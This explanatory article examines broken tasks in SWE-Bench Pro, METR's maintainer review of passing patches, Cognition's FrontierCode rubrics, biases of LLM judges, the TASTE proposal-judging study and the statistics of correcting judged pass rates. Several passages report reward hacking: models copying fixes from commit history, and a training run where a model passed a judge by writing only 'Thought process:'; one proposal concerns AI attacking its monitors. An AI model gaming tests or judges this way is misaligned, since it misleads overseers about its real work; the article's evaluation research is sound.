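In February OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark built by Scale AI. The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI acknowledged that the benchmark was imperfect, but it had found contamination much rarer there, and no model could recite a complete fix.

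The next day, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, urged people not to switch. It described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help, that found many tests barely checked the feature in question. A commenter who had examined the whole set later reported that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

The top score on the 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In mid-June 2026, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index because some models had copied the correct solution from the project's commit history, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports. OpenAI later published its own audit.

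In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked each task, its tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, then a researcher made the final decision. The researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming a view before seeing the filter's analysis, and their review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

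The audit lists four main kinds of flaw. OpenAI's earlier audit has the clearest examples of the first two, which it called "narrow" and "wide" tests.

- *Overly strict tests* reject working solutions over details that the task does not state. An issue in pylint, a tool for checking Python code, requested that its diagrams show the declared types of variables. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears only in the developers' fix. With any other name, a solution fails before the tests have checked any diagram.
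- *Underspecified prompts* leave out something that the tests cover. A pull request in the mathematics library sympy fixed three separate issues with one function. The task describes only one of the three, and the tests cover them all.
- *Low-coverage tests* pass incomplete solutions. A task from the forum software NodeBB was to let people with an invitation register without an email address. Both tests supply an email address, so neither tries the new feature. The LessWrong audit found this one.
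- *Misleading prompts* point to the wrong behaviour. In a task from Open Library, a catalogue of books, the description specified one space where the hidden test required two. An agent that followed the instructions would fail.

Low-coverage tests raise the false pass rate, while the other three flaws raise the false fail rate. The LessWrong audit also found incorrect tests for a tool called flipt, whose "is not one of" operator did the same as "is one of". The benchmark had copied the tests from before the developers corrected the operator, so they passed only if it kept giving the wrong answer.

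The two audits disagree about which flaw is most common. In the LessWrong audit, it is lenient tests. OpenAI's agent-assisted review found lenient tests (low coverage) in only 4.1% of the benchmark, and its engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4%. OpenAI probably undercounted them, because its filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which lenient tests rarely produce, and the engineers only saw tasks that the filter had flagged. Its overall figure of 30% may therefore also be too low.

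The top score, 80.3%, supports the view that some patches were passing for reasons other than skill. If 27–34% of the tasks are broken, only 66–73% are sound, so the top model must have passed some broken ones. Lenient tests could explain part of this, but a model that passed every sound task and every task with low coverage would still score about four or five points lower. The top model must have passed other broken tasks too, by luckily guessing the hidden requirement, remembering it or copying.

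Evaluators can at least prevent copying. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes all of the project's history after the date of the issue and cuts off network access. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index, the ranking changed. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. So a ranking can stay the same after some faulty tests are removed, as in Ding's study, and still change when the whole benchmark is replaced.

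OpenAI attributes the flaws to collecting tasks automatically from project histories. Developers write an issue as part of a conversation with colleagues, and the description, the tests and the final code often don't match. Ding found the same pattern in four other benchmarks. Hidden names affected at least a third of the tasks where the descriptions were release notes or summaries by a language model, and almost none where people had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests.

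### What maintainers made of the passing patches

The audits mostly found good patches that fail the tests. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of the opposite mistake, bad patches that pass. Four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest.

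The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR did not tell them who had written each patch. It asked them to review each one as they would any pull request, but to overlook missing tests. The project's automatic checks were unavailable. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason.

Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers now accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline. Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 74% of the problems and the maintainers accept patches for 34%. Dividing 34 by 68 gives an adjusted acceptance rate of 50%, which narrows the gap with the test pass rate from 40 points to 24.

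The adjusted gap averaged about 24 points across the five models, with a standard error of 2.7; the unadjusted gap was about 35 points. Roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests would not have been merged.

The size of the gap depends on the adjustment. Dividing by the baseline assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch (*f* = 0 in the refund shop formula). If they sometimes do, the adjusted scores are too high and the real gap is larger. But a maintainer may also have recognised a human patch as one the project had already merged, which would raise the baseline and make the gap look larger than it is.

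METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. In the mildest group, the code worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. In the second group, the patches solved the issue but broke something else. In the most serious group, the patches did not solve the issue properly, even though they had passed the tests. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but more of its passing patches did not solve the issue properly. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the models improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was noticeably weaker than Anthropic's models.

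A complaint about style matters less to a user than a remaining bug, so METR also counted every patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The scores were still about half of those from the tests, which means minor objections do not explain the gap.

METR also found that the gap was widening by about 10 points a year, but that result was much weaker and largely disappeared when METR counted only the models that led the field at release. The gap shows how far a test score overstates finished work, but not what these agents could have done with feedback. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor would revise the patch after the maintainer's comments. The models are also now more than a year old.

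### Why METR found so few good patches rejected

In a brief check, METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, from 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. A month earlier, OpenAI had found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems it audited. These findings seem to conflict mostly because METR and OpenAI chose different things to examine.

OpenAI started with the problems that a strong model kept failing. METR used failed patches that happened to come up in a pilot and a later check, some of them from much weaker models. A weak model fails mostly because its code is wrong. As models get stronger, they solve most of the sound problems, so flawed problems make up a growing share of the ones they still fail.

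The 82 flawed problems show how large this effect can be. If no model passes them, a model that solves half of the other 418 problems fails 291 in total, and 28% of its failures are on flawed problems. With the same tests, a model that solves 95% of the other problems fails only 103, and 80% of its failures are on flawed problems.

They also counted different things. OpenAI counted a problem as flawed if its tests could reject a correct solution. METR counted a rejection as wrongful only if the maintainers would have merged the agent's patch. A patch that fails an unfair test may be unfit to merge for other reasons, and the maintainers turned down about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. METR's reviewers also covered only three of the twelve projects, and none of the examples in OpenAI's 2026 audit came from those three.

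Finally, the one wrongful rejection in 27 comes from a very small sample. Even if tests wrongly rejected valid patches on 10% of such issues, a sample of that size would contain at most one case almost a quarter of the time. METR had reasonable grounds to treat wrongful rejections as rare for the models it studied, but its result does not carry over to the strongest models of 2026.

### How FrontierCode grades a patch

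In June 2026 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released a benchmark meant to deal with both kinds of mistake. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines success as a pull request that the project's maintainer would merge, and cites METR's findings as one reason. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 projects they work on, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, and an agent has to work out the rest from the code and the project's guidelines, as a human contributor would.

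Each task has a rubric. Unit tests apply some of its criteria, and other methods apply the rest:

| Criterion | Method | The patch passes if |
|---|---|---|
| The code does what it should | Unit tests, added to the project for the occasion | All the tests pass |
| The same, on complex tasks | Unit tests that a language model first adapts to the patch | The adapted tests pass |
| Existing features still work, and the code meets build and style rules | A command, such as the project's own build or style check | The command ends without an error |
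| The agent's own tests are meaningful | Those tests, run on the old code | The tests fail |
| The patch changes only what it needs to | Limits on files and size, sometimes with an LLM judge | The changes stay within the limits |
| The code is readable and follows the project's conventions | An LLM judge with written instructions | The judge's score reaches a threshold |

The maintainer marks each criterion as a *blocker* or a *non-blocker*. Blockers cover faults that would stop a merge, such as wrong behaviour, poor performance or changes to unrelated files. Non-blockers cover things like style and readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the rubric it meets, so a patch that misses a quarter of the total weight scores 75%.

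Running the agent's tests on the old code applies SWE-bench's FAIL_TO_PASS rule to the agent's own work. A test for a bug should fail while the bug is still there, so a test that passes on the old code isn't testing the fix. A useless test can still pass this check. If a patch adds a new function, any C++ test that calls the function will fail to compile on the old code, even if it checks nothing useful.

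Cognition handles problems like `get_annotation` with mutagent, a tool that uses a language model to edit the tests or the application code until names and wording match. The tests then run as usual. If the refund shop's test checks that `refund_total` is 40, but an agent has named the value `amount_returned`, the tool should change the name in the test and leave the 40 alone. If it also changed the 40 to match a wrong amount, the test would pass a bad patch. This editing step adds some of the unreliability of an LLM judge to an otherwise fixed rule, and Lu and colleagues do not give a separate error rate for it.

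Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, from the same month, has a similar remedy, in which an agent follows experts' instructions to write tests that suit each submitted solution.

### Trying to fool the rubric

Before a FrontierCode task goes into use, its author tests the rubric for false passes and false fails. First the author imitates a lazy or hostile programmer and looks for a wrong or incomplete solution that passes. Then the author writes a valid solution quite unlike the official one and sees whether it fails. Devin also looks for ways to cheat.

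The author must also write four solutions of different quality, with target scores from 0 to 100%. These are meant to catch cases where the weighted rubric ranks two working patches in the wrong order, an error that a pass-or-fail unit test can't make. An experienced colleague and a Cognition researcher then review the task, and most tasks go back for changes more than once.

An application team can copy this procedure at a much smaller scale. The shop's test checks that the sum in the reply equals the sum in the decision. If it only looks for the characters "$40", it would wrongly pass a lazy reply that mentions "$40" as the price of the kettle but never promises to refund it, and wrongly fail an unusual but valid reply that says "forty dollars". A developer could find both errors in a few minutes by running the test on replies like these. But a test's author can only try the tricks they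 think of, and a model under training will try far more.

### Is the LOG_WARNING rule about quality or taste?

One of Cognition's published examples comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. The task is to create a `LOG_WARNING()` function and use it for every warning in the program. The function has to add the prefix "warning:" and send the message to standard error, the channel where programs usually report problems.

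One blocker requires each multi-line warning to go through a single call to `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the remaining lines straight to standard error. A user would see the same text either way, so an ordinary test of the program's output cannot distinguish the two versions.

Lu and colleagues object that the model's version only works as long as `LOG_WARNING()` and standard error are the same channel. If a developer later changes the function to send warnings to a file, a message logged with a single call moves there whole, but in the model's version only the first line moves and the rest still appears on the screen. This is a practical fault that the function should have prevented, since the task was to route all warning logs through it. The criterion therefore measures quality, but a kind that matters only if somebody changes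 the code.

Making it a blocker is more debatable. In a real review, the maintainer would leave a comment and the author would fix the line in a minute, but on FrontierCode the patch scores zero, the same as a patch that does not work. Another maintainer might have made the same point a non-blocker. METR's maintainers turned down nearly a third of patches that their own projects had merged, so experienced people differ on what should block a merge. For each FrontierCode task, a maintainer of that project decides what counts as a blocker, with advice from colleagues and Cognition.

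### FrontierCode 2.0 and current scores

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overtook it with 29.3% on the hardest 50, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 scored 80.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark on 27 October. It draws on 55% more projects than version 1.1 and has 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent should infer. For example, if an issue reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a closely related part, the agent should fix both.

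Hidden requirements, which the audits of SWE-bench treated as flaws, are fair if a competent programmer could work them out. Someone who reads the surrounding code can find a second copy of a bug but can't work out the name that another developer chose for a function. Engineers will disagree about some requirements between these two cases, and the more a benchmark relies on inference, the more of those it will have.

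Cognition published scores for eight models on both versions:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2, in the announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

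The new version separates the eight models much more clearly, with 28 points between the best and worst instead of 11. Since one failed blocker reduces a score to zero, adding blockers lowers scores even if the models are no worse at writing code. A score of 45.5% combines the share of patches that pass with how well those patches do on the rest of the rubric, so it does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of all the patches.

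"Mergeable" may also no longer be the right word for the standard. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the pull request the project merged. Cognition says its audits often found overlooked cases in the original code, and in one project an auditing agent found a security hole. Correcting these faults improves the ground truth, but an agent may then have to do better than the human whose work the maintainers accepted.

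### Who audits the new benchmark?

Cognition has a commercial interest in the benchmark. It sells Devin to customers from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), and trains its own coding models. A benchmark that requires more than working code suits a company that markets its agent on quality. However, the results do not obviously help Cognition, whose SWE-2 model came third of eight on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0.

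The company's main claim about accuracy is hard to interpret because the post states it in two ways. Near the top, Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, where a false positive is a wrong solution that passes. Further down, they report 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks", and misclassifications also include correct solutions that fail. The same number is unlikely to be right for both. If it applies only to false positives, FrontierCode could have become stricter but also started rejecting more good patches. When most patches fail, wrongly rejecting good ones would distort scores more than passing wrong ones.

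Outsiders cannot check FrontierCode's tasks, because Cognition keeps them private to prevent contamination. This is a real benefit, given how much of SWE-bench the models had memorised. But a LessWrong user could show what was wrong with SWE-Bench Pro within a day of OpenAI recommending it only because its tasks were public. Epoch AI takes the scores on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page from Cognition's own leaderboard, and labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

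Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". A benchmark's owner would publish audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The owner could publish much of this without releasing the tasks. For example, Cognition could have outside engineers grade a sample of patches, then publish how often FrontierCode passed bad patches and how often it rejected good ones.

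## LLM judges, from rating chat answers to choosing between research proposals

FrontierCode uses an LLM judge to assess readability because no fixed rule can decide whether code is easy to read. The same is true of most text written for people, including the refund shop's replies. A judge takes minutes to set up, but it returns a verdict even when it cannot distinguish between outputs, so the builder has to measure how often its verdicts are right.

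### How to build a judge

For the refund shop, the prompt of a judge that looks for unauthorised promises could read:

> Below are a shop's refund policy, a customer's email and a draft reply. Decide whether the reply promises the customer anything the policy does not offer. Ignore tone and length. First quote each promise in the reply, with the sentence of the policy that covers it. If no sentence covers it, say so. End with one word: PASS, FAIL or UNSURE.

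The prompt covers only one fault. A judge asked whether the reply is "good" could more easily reward other qualities, such as warmth. The shop can use the third verdict to pick out doubtful replies and hand them to staff.

This judge looks at one reply at a time, as any guardrail must. To choose between two outputs, developers can instead show the judge both and ask which is better. The judge then doesn't have to apply a scale consistently, so a model that gives almost everything four out of five may still pick one output over the other. But a comparison doesn't show whether both outputs are bad, and comparing every pair among ten replies takes 45 verdicts.

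The prompt can also include a reference answer, such as the staff's decision on an old email. Judges that apply a rubric written by experts or pick one answer out of many use the same basic setup.

An LLM judge should give its reasons before its verdict, because a model writes its text in order and a verdict that comes first cannot draw on the reasons that follow. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models choose between pairs of research proposals. Its prompt asks for 80 to 120 words of reasoning, then the probability that the first proposal is better. The paper shows each pair in both orders and averages the results. If a judge gives a proposal a 70% chance when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 55%, so that proposal wins narrowly.

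### GPT-4 as a judge in 2023

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) popularised the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from creative writing to mathematics. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The researchers compared GPT-4's choices with those of people. For MT-Bench, these people were mostly graduate students.

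On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. Excluding ties, GPT-4 and an expert preferred the same answer 85% of the time, and two experts did so 81% of the time. With ties as a third possible verdict, the figures were 66% and 63%.

That average covers easy and hard comparisons. Agreement was around 70% when the two answers came from models of similar strength and close to 100% when one model was far better. A team comparing two versions of the same application is usually making a hard comparison. Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a person and a judge can both miss the same confidently stated mistake.

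Zheng and colleagues found three biases:

- *Order.* They had one model answer each question twice, which gave pairs of similar answers, and showed each pair in both orders. GPT-4 stuck to its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. When they switched, both mostly favoured whichever answer came first.
- *Length.* They padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list that each answer already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded answer higher in 91% of cases, GPT-4 in 9%.
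- *Own style.* Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher, and Claude-v1 about 25%. The researchers thought the data too thin to settle the matter.

They also found that GPT-4 was weak at marking mathematics. With a plain prompt, it misjudged 14 of 20 comparisons on problems that it could solve, because the answers it was comparing misled it. When it first solved each problem separately and then received its own solution as a reference, it misjudged three.

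### Judges on questions with a correct answer

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* to test LLM judges without relying on human preferences. They had a model answer each difficult question in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding several times, then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Both came from the same model, so style gave few clues. GPT-4o picked the correct answer about 57% of the time, not much better than guessing. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, reached 75%.

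*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) explains part of this. It compares judges with human labels on 1,200 model responses and finds that a model grades well on the questions it can answer itself and badly on the others. Overall agreement with people can hide this if most questions are easy. Good human-written reference answers helped so much that a small model using them agreed with people more often than GPT-4o using model-written ones. At the refund shop, a judge that misreads the 30-day rule will pass replies that make the same mistake. Including staff decisions in the judge's prompt would prevent that.

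A model that answers better than its rivals should prefer its own answers when it judges, so self-preference is not always bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with known answers to separate justified self-preference from bias. Strong models mostly preferred their own answers when those answers were correct. But when their own answers were wrong, strong models were more likely than weak ones to prefer them anyway. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias.

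A preference for longer answers is similarly ambiguous, because a longer answer may contain more useful information, but the effect can be too large for that to explain it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared a GPT-4 model's answers under different instructions with its standard answers. Its win rate was 23% when told to be concise and 64% when told to be detailed. A statistical adjustment for length narrowed the range to 42–52%.

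The 2026 figures on order bias are more informative than the older ones because Baig and colleagues also measured how much a verdict changes when the same question is repeated. Swapping two proposals changed the probability given by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 24 points on average, but repeating the question in the same order changed it by 19 points, so most of the apparent order bias was ordinary inconsistency. For Claude Fable 5, both figures were 4 points. A team that swaps the order without also repeating the question in the same order will overestimate the bias, though averaging over both orders is still sensible.

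Some faults in a judge rarely appear until something searches for them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a model stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Thought process:". The judge kept accepting these openings, even though it had the correct answers to compare them with. Other judges often accepted such openings too, and even a single colon. A sample of normal answers would not have revealed this fault, because people and models that haven't been trained against a judge don't submit answers like these.

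### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

A research proposal can't be checked against a correct answer, and finding out whether it was good takes months of work. For TASTE, Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that people had written for a four-month AI safety fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have prompted them, then wrote 135 new proposals answering 45 such questions. One of these proposals would test whether an AI system can attack its monitors more effectively by observing side effects such as delays.

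Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal. They then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time. Transcripts of the discussions show that somebody had misread the proposal in 17% of the disagreements, the researchers expected different results from a technique in 23%, and they gave different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty in 21%. When experts disagree about a pair of proposals, they have no shared view for a judge to match.

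Overall, agreement with researchers from the other discussion fell from 53% before discussion to 49% after it. Among verdicts in which the researcher felt strongly confident, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, and it was higher still when that researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that met both conditions and limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs, each with one researcher's preference as the ground truth. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time.

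TASTE therefore covers cases where an expert saw a clear difference. It may still be harder than sorting a typical batch of proposals, because Opus 4.6 had already filtered TASTE's proposals for quality, which probably removed many of the faults a language model can spot. A judge that does badly on TASTE might still be useful for rejecting the worst proposals in an unfiltered batch.

### How the models did

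Fable 5 ranked first among the 19 models, matching the experts' labels 60% of the time. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached 59% and xAI's Grok 4.5 reached 58%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do well on general tests of AI agents, scored 51% and 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%.

All of those scores come from prompts that included the instructions given to the human researchers, which Baig and colleagues call a rubric. They also tried leaving it out, and adding examples of the researchers' past scores and comments:

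| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |

The rubric raised all five scores, though two rose only slightly. Adding examples to the prompt had mixed results. The models' written reasons suggest this was because, with examples, they often relied on crude patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. The standard prompt also asked the model to predict one researcher's scores. When the prompt asked for the model's own opinion instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and Fable 5 stayed at 60%.

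On the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, 16 of the 19 models scored below 50% when they could see that question. They dwelt on how well each proposal answered it, despite instructions in the rubric not to. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on these pairs by 17 points on average. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but the result matters for anyone hoping to fix a judge by taking a vote among several, because a vote won't correct an error that all the judges share.

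A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor Fable 5 had much opportunity to judge the proposals well. The commenter estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and said that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. More effort seems to have helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest. It was the only model whose score rose with effort both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

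Models do much better at a related job, designing experiments when they can see the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight research problems and measured how much compute they needed to reach a given score. A separate coding agent ran the models' experiments and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It could drop an idea when an experiment failed, whereas a judge of proposals has to predict the failure from the text.

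### What 92 pairs can show

A judge that flips a coin will match about half of the 92 labels, but rarely exactly half. If *a* is the chance of a match on each pair and *n* the number of pairs, then

standard error = √(*a* × (1 − *a*) / *n*)

The standard error for a coin-flipper is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 percentage points. About 95% of coin-flippers would score within two standard errors of 50%, or between 40% and 60%.

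Fable 5's score, about 55 matches out of 92, is at the edge of that range. A single coin-flipper has roughly a 4% chance of doing at least that well, but Fable 5 was the best of 19, and the chance that at least one of 19 independent coin-flippers reaches 55 is about one in two. The 19 scores as a group also look like guessing. They average 52%, and their standard deviation of 5.1 points is almost exactly what chance alone would produce. Fable 5's improvement with effort is some evidence that its score was more than luck, but it comes from the same 92 pairs.

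The ranking of the models therefore means very little. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses at random, a test would need about 200 independent pairs. Distinguishing a 60% judge from a 55% judge would take about 1,500. The same caution applies to the table of prompts, where many of the differences are smaller than ten points.

The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the human researchers looks more solid, but its standard error of about 7 points assumes that the pairs are independent. The 92 pairs reuse 50 proposals, four of which appear ten times each. On the 52 pairs without those four, the human estimate falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, a gap of 8 points with a standard error of about 9. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model whose choices don't match that person's taste scores much lower.

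The human figure is also uncertain. Often no other single researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people, which they believe slightly understates agreement. In their summary of the study, they report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where a direct comparison was possible. But they chose the filters partly because doing so raised agreement among these same ten people, so a new group might agree less.

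Seven of the 19 models scored below 50%, but a score slightly below 50% is as likely to be luck as one slightly above. A judge would have to match 36 or fewer of the 92 labels (39%) to fall below the range expected from random guessing. A score that low would mean the judge was detecting a real difference between the proposals but choosing the ones the experts liked less. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro's 41% is within the range. The scores also don't clearly rise with release date. Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, scored 56%, and Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, scored 51%.

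These results are a reason not to let models like these make the final choice between two research proposals that both look respectable. But 92 pairs cannot show that models cannot judge proposals at all.

### Correcting a judged pass rate

A judge that makes many mistakes can still give a good estimate of an application's overall quality, provided the builder knows how often it makes each kind. The formula for the measured pass rate, solved for the share of good outputs, becomes

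true share = (observed pass rate − false pass rate) / (true pass rate − false pass rate)

The evaluator that sorted the shop's 100 outputs passed 78 of them. Its true pass rate was 90% and its false pass rate was 30%, so the correction gives (0.78 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80, the same share that staff found. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

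The answer is exact here only because all three rates came from the same 100 outputs. In practice, the shop would measure the judge's error rates on those 100 and then apply them to new replies. If the judge passes 78% of 1,000 new replies, the corrected estimate is again 80%. But the false pass rate of 30% came from only 20 bad outputs, so the true rate could easily be 15% or 45%. Allowing for the uncertainty in all three rates, the 95% range is about 12 points either side of 80%. If staff checked 100 of the new replies by hand instead, the range would be about 8 points either side. Reusing old error rates therefore saves labour but makes the estimate less precise, which readers can't see if the shop reports only "80%".

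The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, but a new version of the application can change them. For example, 80% of the replies might still be good, but the bad ones might be more polished, so that the judge now passes half of them. The observed pass rate would rise to 82%, and correcting it with the old error rates would give 87%. The shop would see a seven-point improvement even though the share of good replies hadn't changed. The shop can protect against this only by having staff label some outputs from each new version.

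A third difficulty arises when the judge passes good and bad outputs at similar rates. With a true pass rate of 60% and a false pass rate of 50%, the shop would divide by the difference, 0.10, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the estimate. The estimate can also fall below zero or above 100%. If the two rates are equal, no formula can estimate the share of good outputs from the verdicts, because they contain no information about it.

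Comparisons shrink in the same way. If a judge picks the better of two outputs with probability *a*, whichever version wrote it, and one version is truly better in a share *w* of cases, then

measured win rate = (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1) × *w*

If a judge is right 60% of the time, as Fable 5 was on TASTE, a version that truly wins 60% of comparisons will appear to win only 52%. Detecting that two-point lead over 50% takes about 25 times as many comparisons as detecting the true ten-point lead. If the judge also favours one version's style, more comparisons will only make the team more confident in the wrong answer.

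Even a perfect correction shows the shop only how many bad replies passed, not which ones, so it doesn't help a guardrail.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Another approach doesn't need separate error rates. The judge grades every output, staff check a random sample of the same outputs, and the shop adjusts the judge's overall pass rate by the average difference in the sample. In the 100-output example, staff passed 80 and the judge passed 78, so the shop would add two percentage points to the judge's pass rate for the full set. On average, this adjustment removes the judge's bias. With the judge's grades, staff need to check fewer outputs to get an equally reliable estimate.

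Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such method can cut the number of human labels by more than half.

The reason is that a judge needs fewer errors than the model makes before its rejections become trustworthy. With unlimited judged outputs and the best possible weighting,

labels needed with the judge / labels needed without it = 1 − *ρ*²

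where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the ground truth. The shop's model gets 80 of 100 outputs right, so a judge no more accurate than the model makes at least 20 wrong verdicts. If all 20 are false passes, the judge passes everything. It is then right 80% of the time and completely useless. The best case is for all 20 to be false fails. The judge then rejects the 20 bad outputs along with 20 good ones, *ρ*² is 0.375, and the shop can save 37.5% of its labels. As the model gets closer to perfect, this best case approaches one half but never reaches it, because half of the judge's rejections are still wrong.

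A judge that is somewhat better than the model may not save staff much checking either. The evaluator in the 100-output example makes 14 wrong verdicts, while the model produces 20 bad outputs. The evaluator's *ρ*² is about 0.34, so staff would still have to check 66 outputs where they would otherwise check 100. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the savings were smaller than the theoretical limit.

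The limit matters most for the newest models, because a team using the best model available has no better one to judge it. It matters less when a large model grades a small one, or when the judge has information the application lacked, such as a staff decision to compare with. Choices between research proposals have no such reference, and a judge that is right about them 60% of the time has a *ρ*² of 0.04, so it would save four expert labels in every hundred.

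## HealthBench and rubrics written by experts

An LLM judge does better with a reference answer, but many requests have no single correct answer. For these requests, experts can write a rubric that the judge can apply one criterion at a time. OpenAI did this on a large scale for HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations that it released in May 2025.

### How OpenAI built HealthBench

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations between a language model and either a member of the public or a health worker. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some are synthetic and others came from people trying to expose models' weaknesses. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test must write "the best possible response" to it, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities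 of health AI systems* (2025).

A group of 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria, about ten for each conversation. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to an open-source version of the benchmark, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy and 16% awareness of context, such as noticing that the user has left out something important. The rest cover communication and following instructions.

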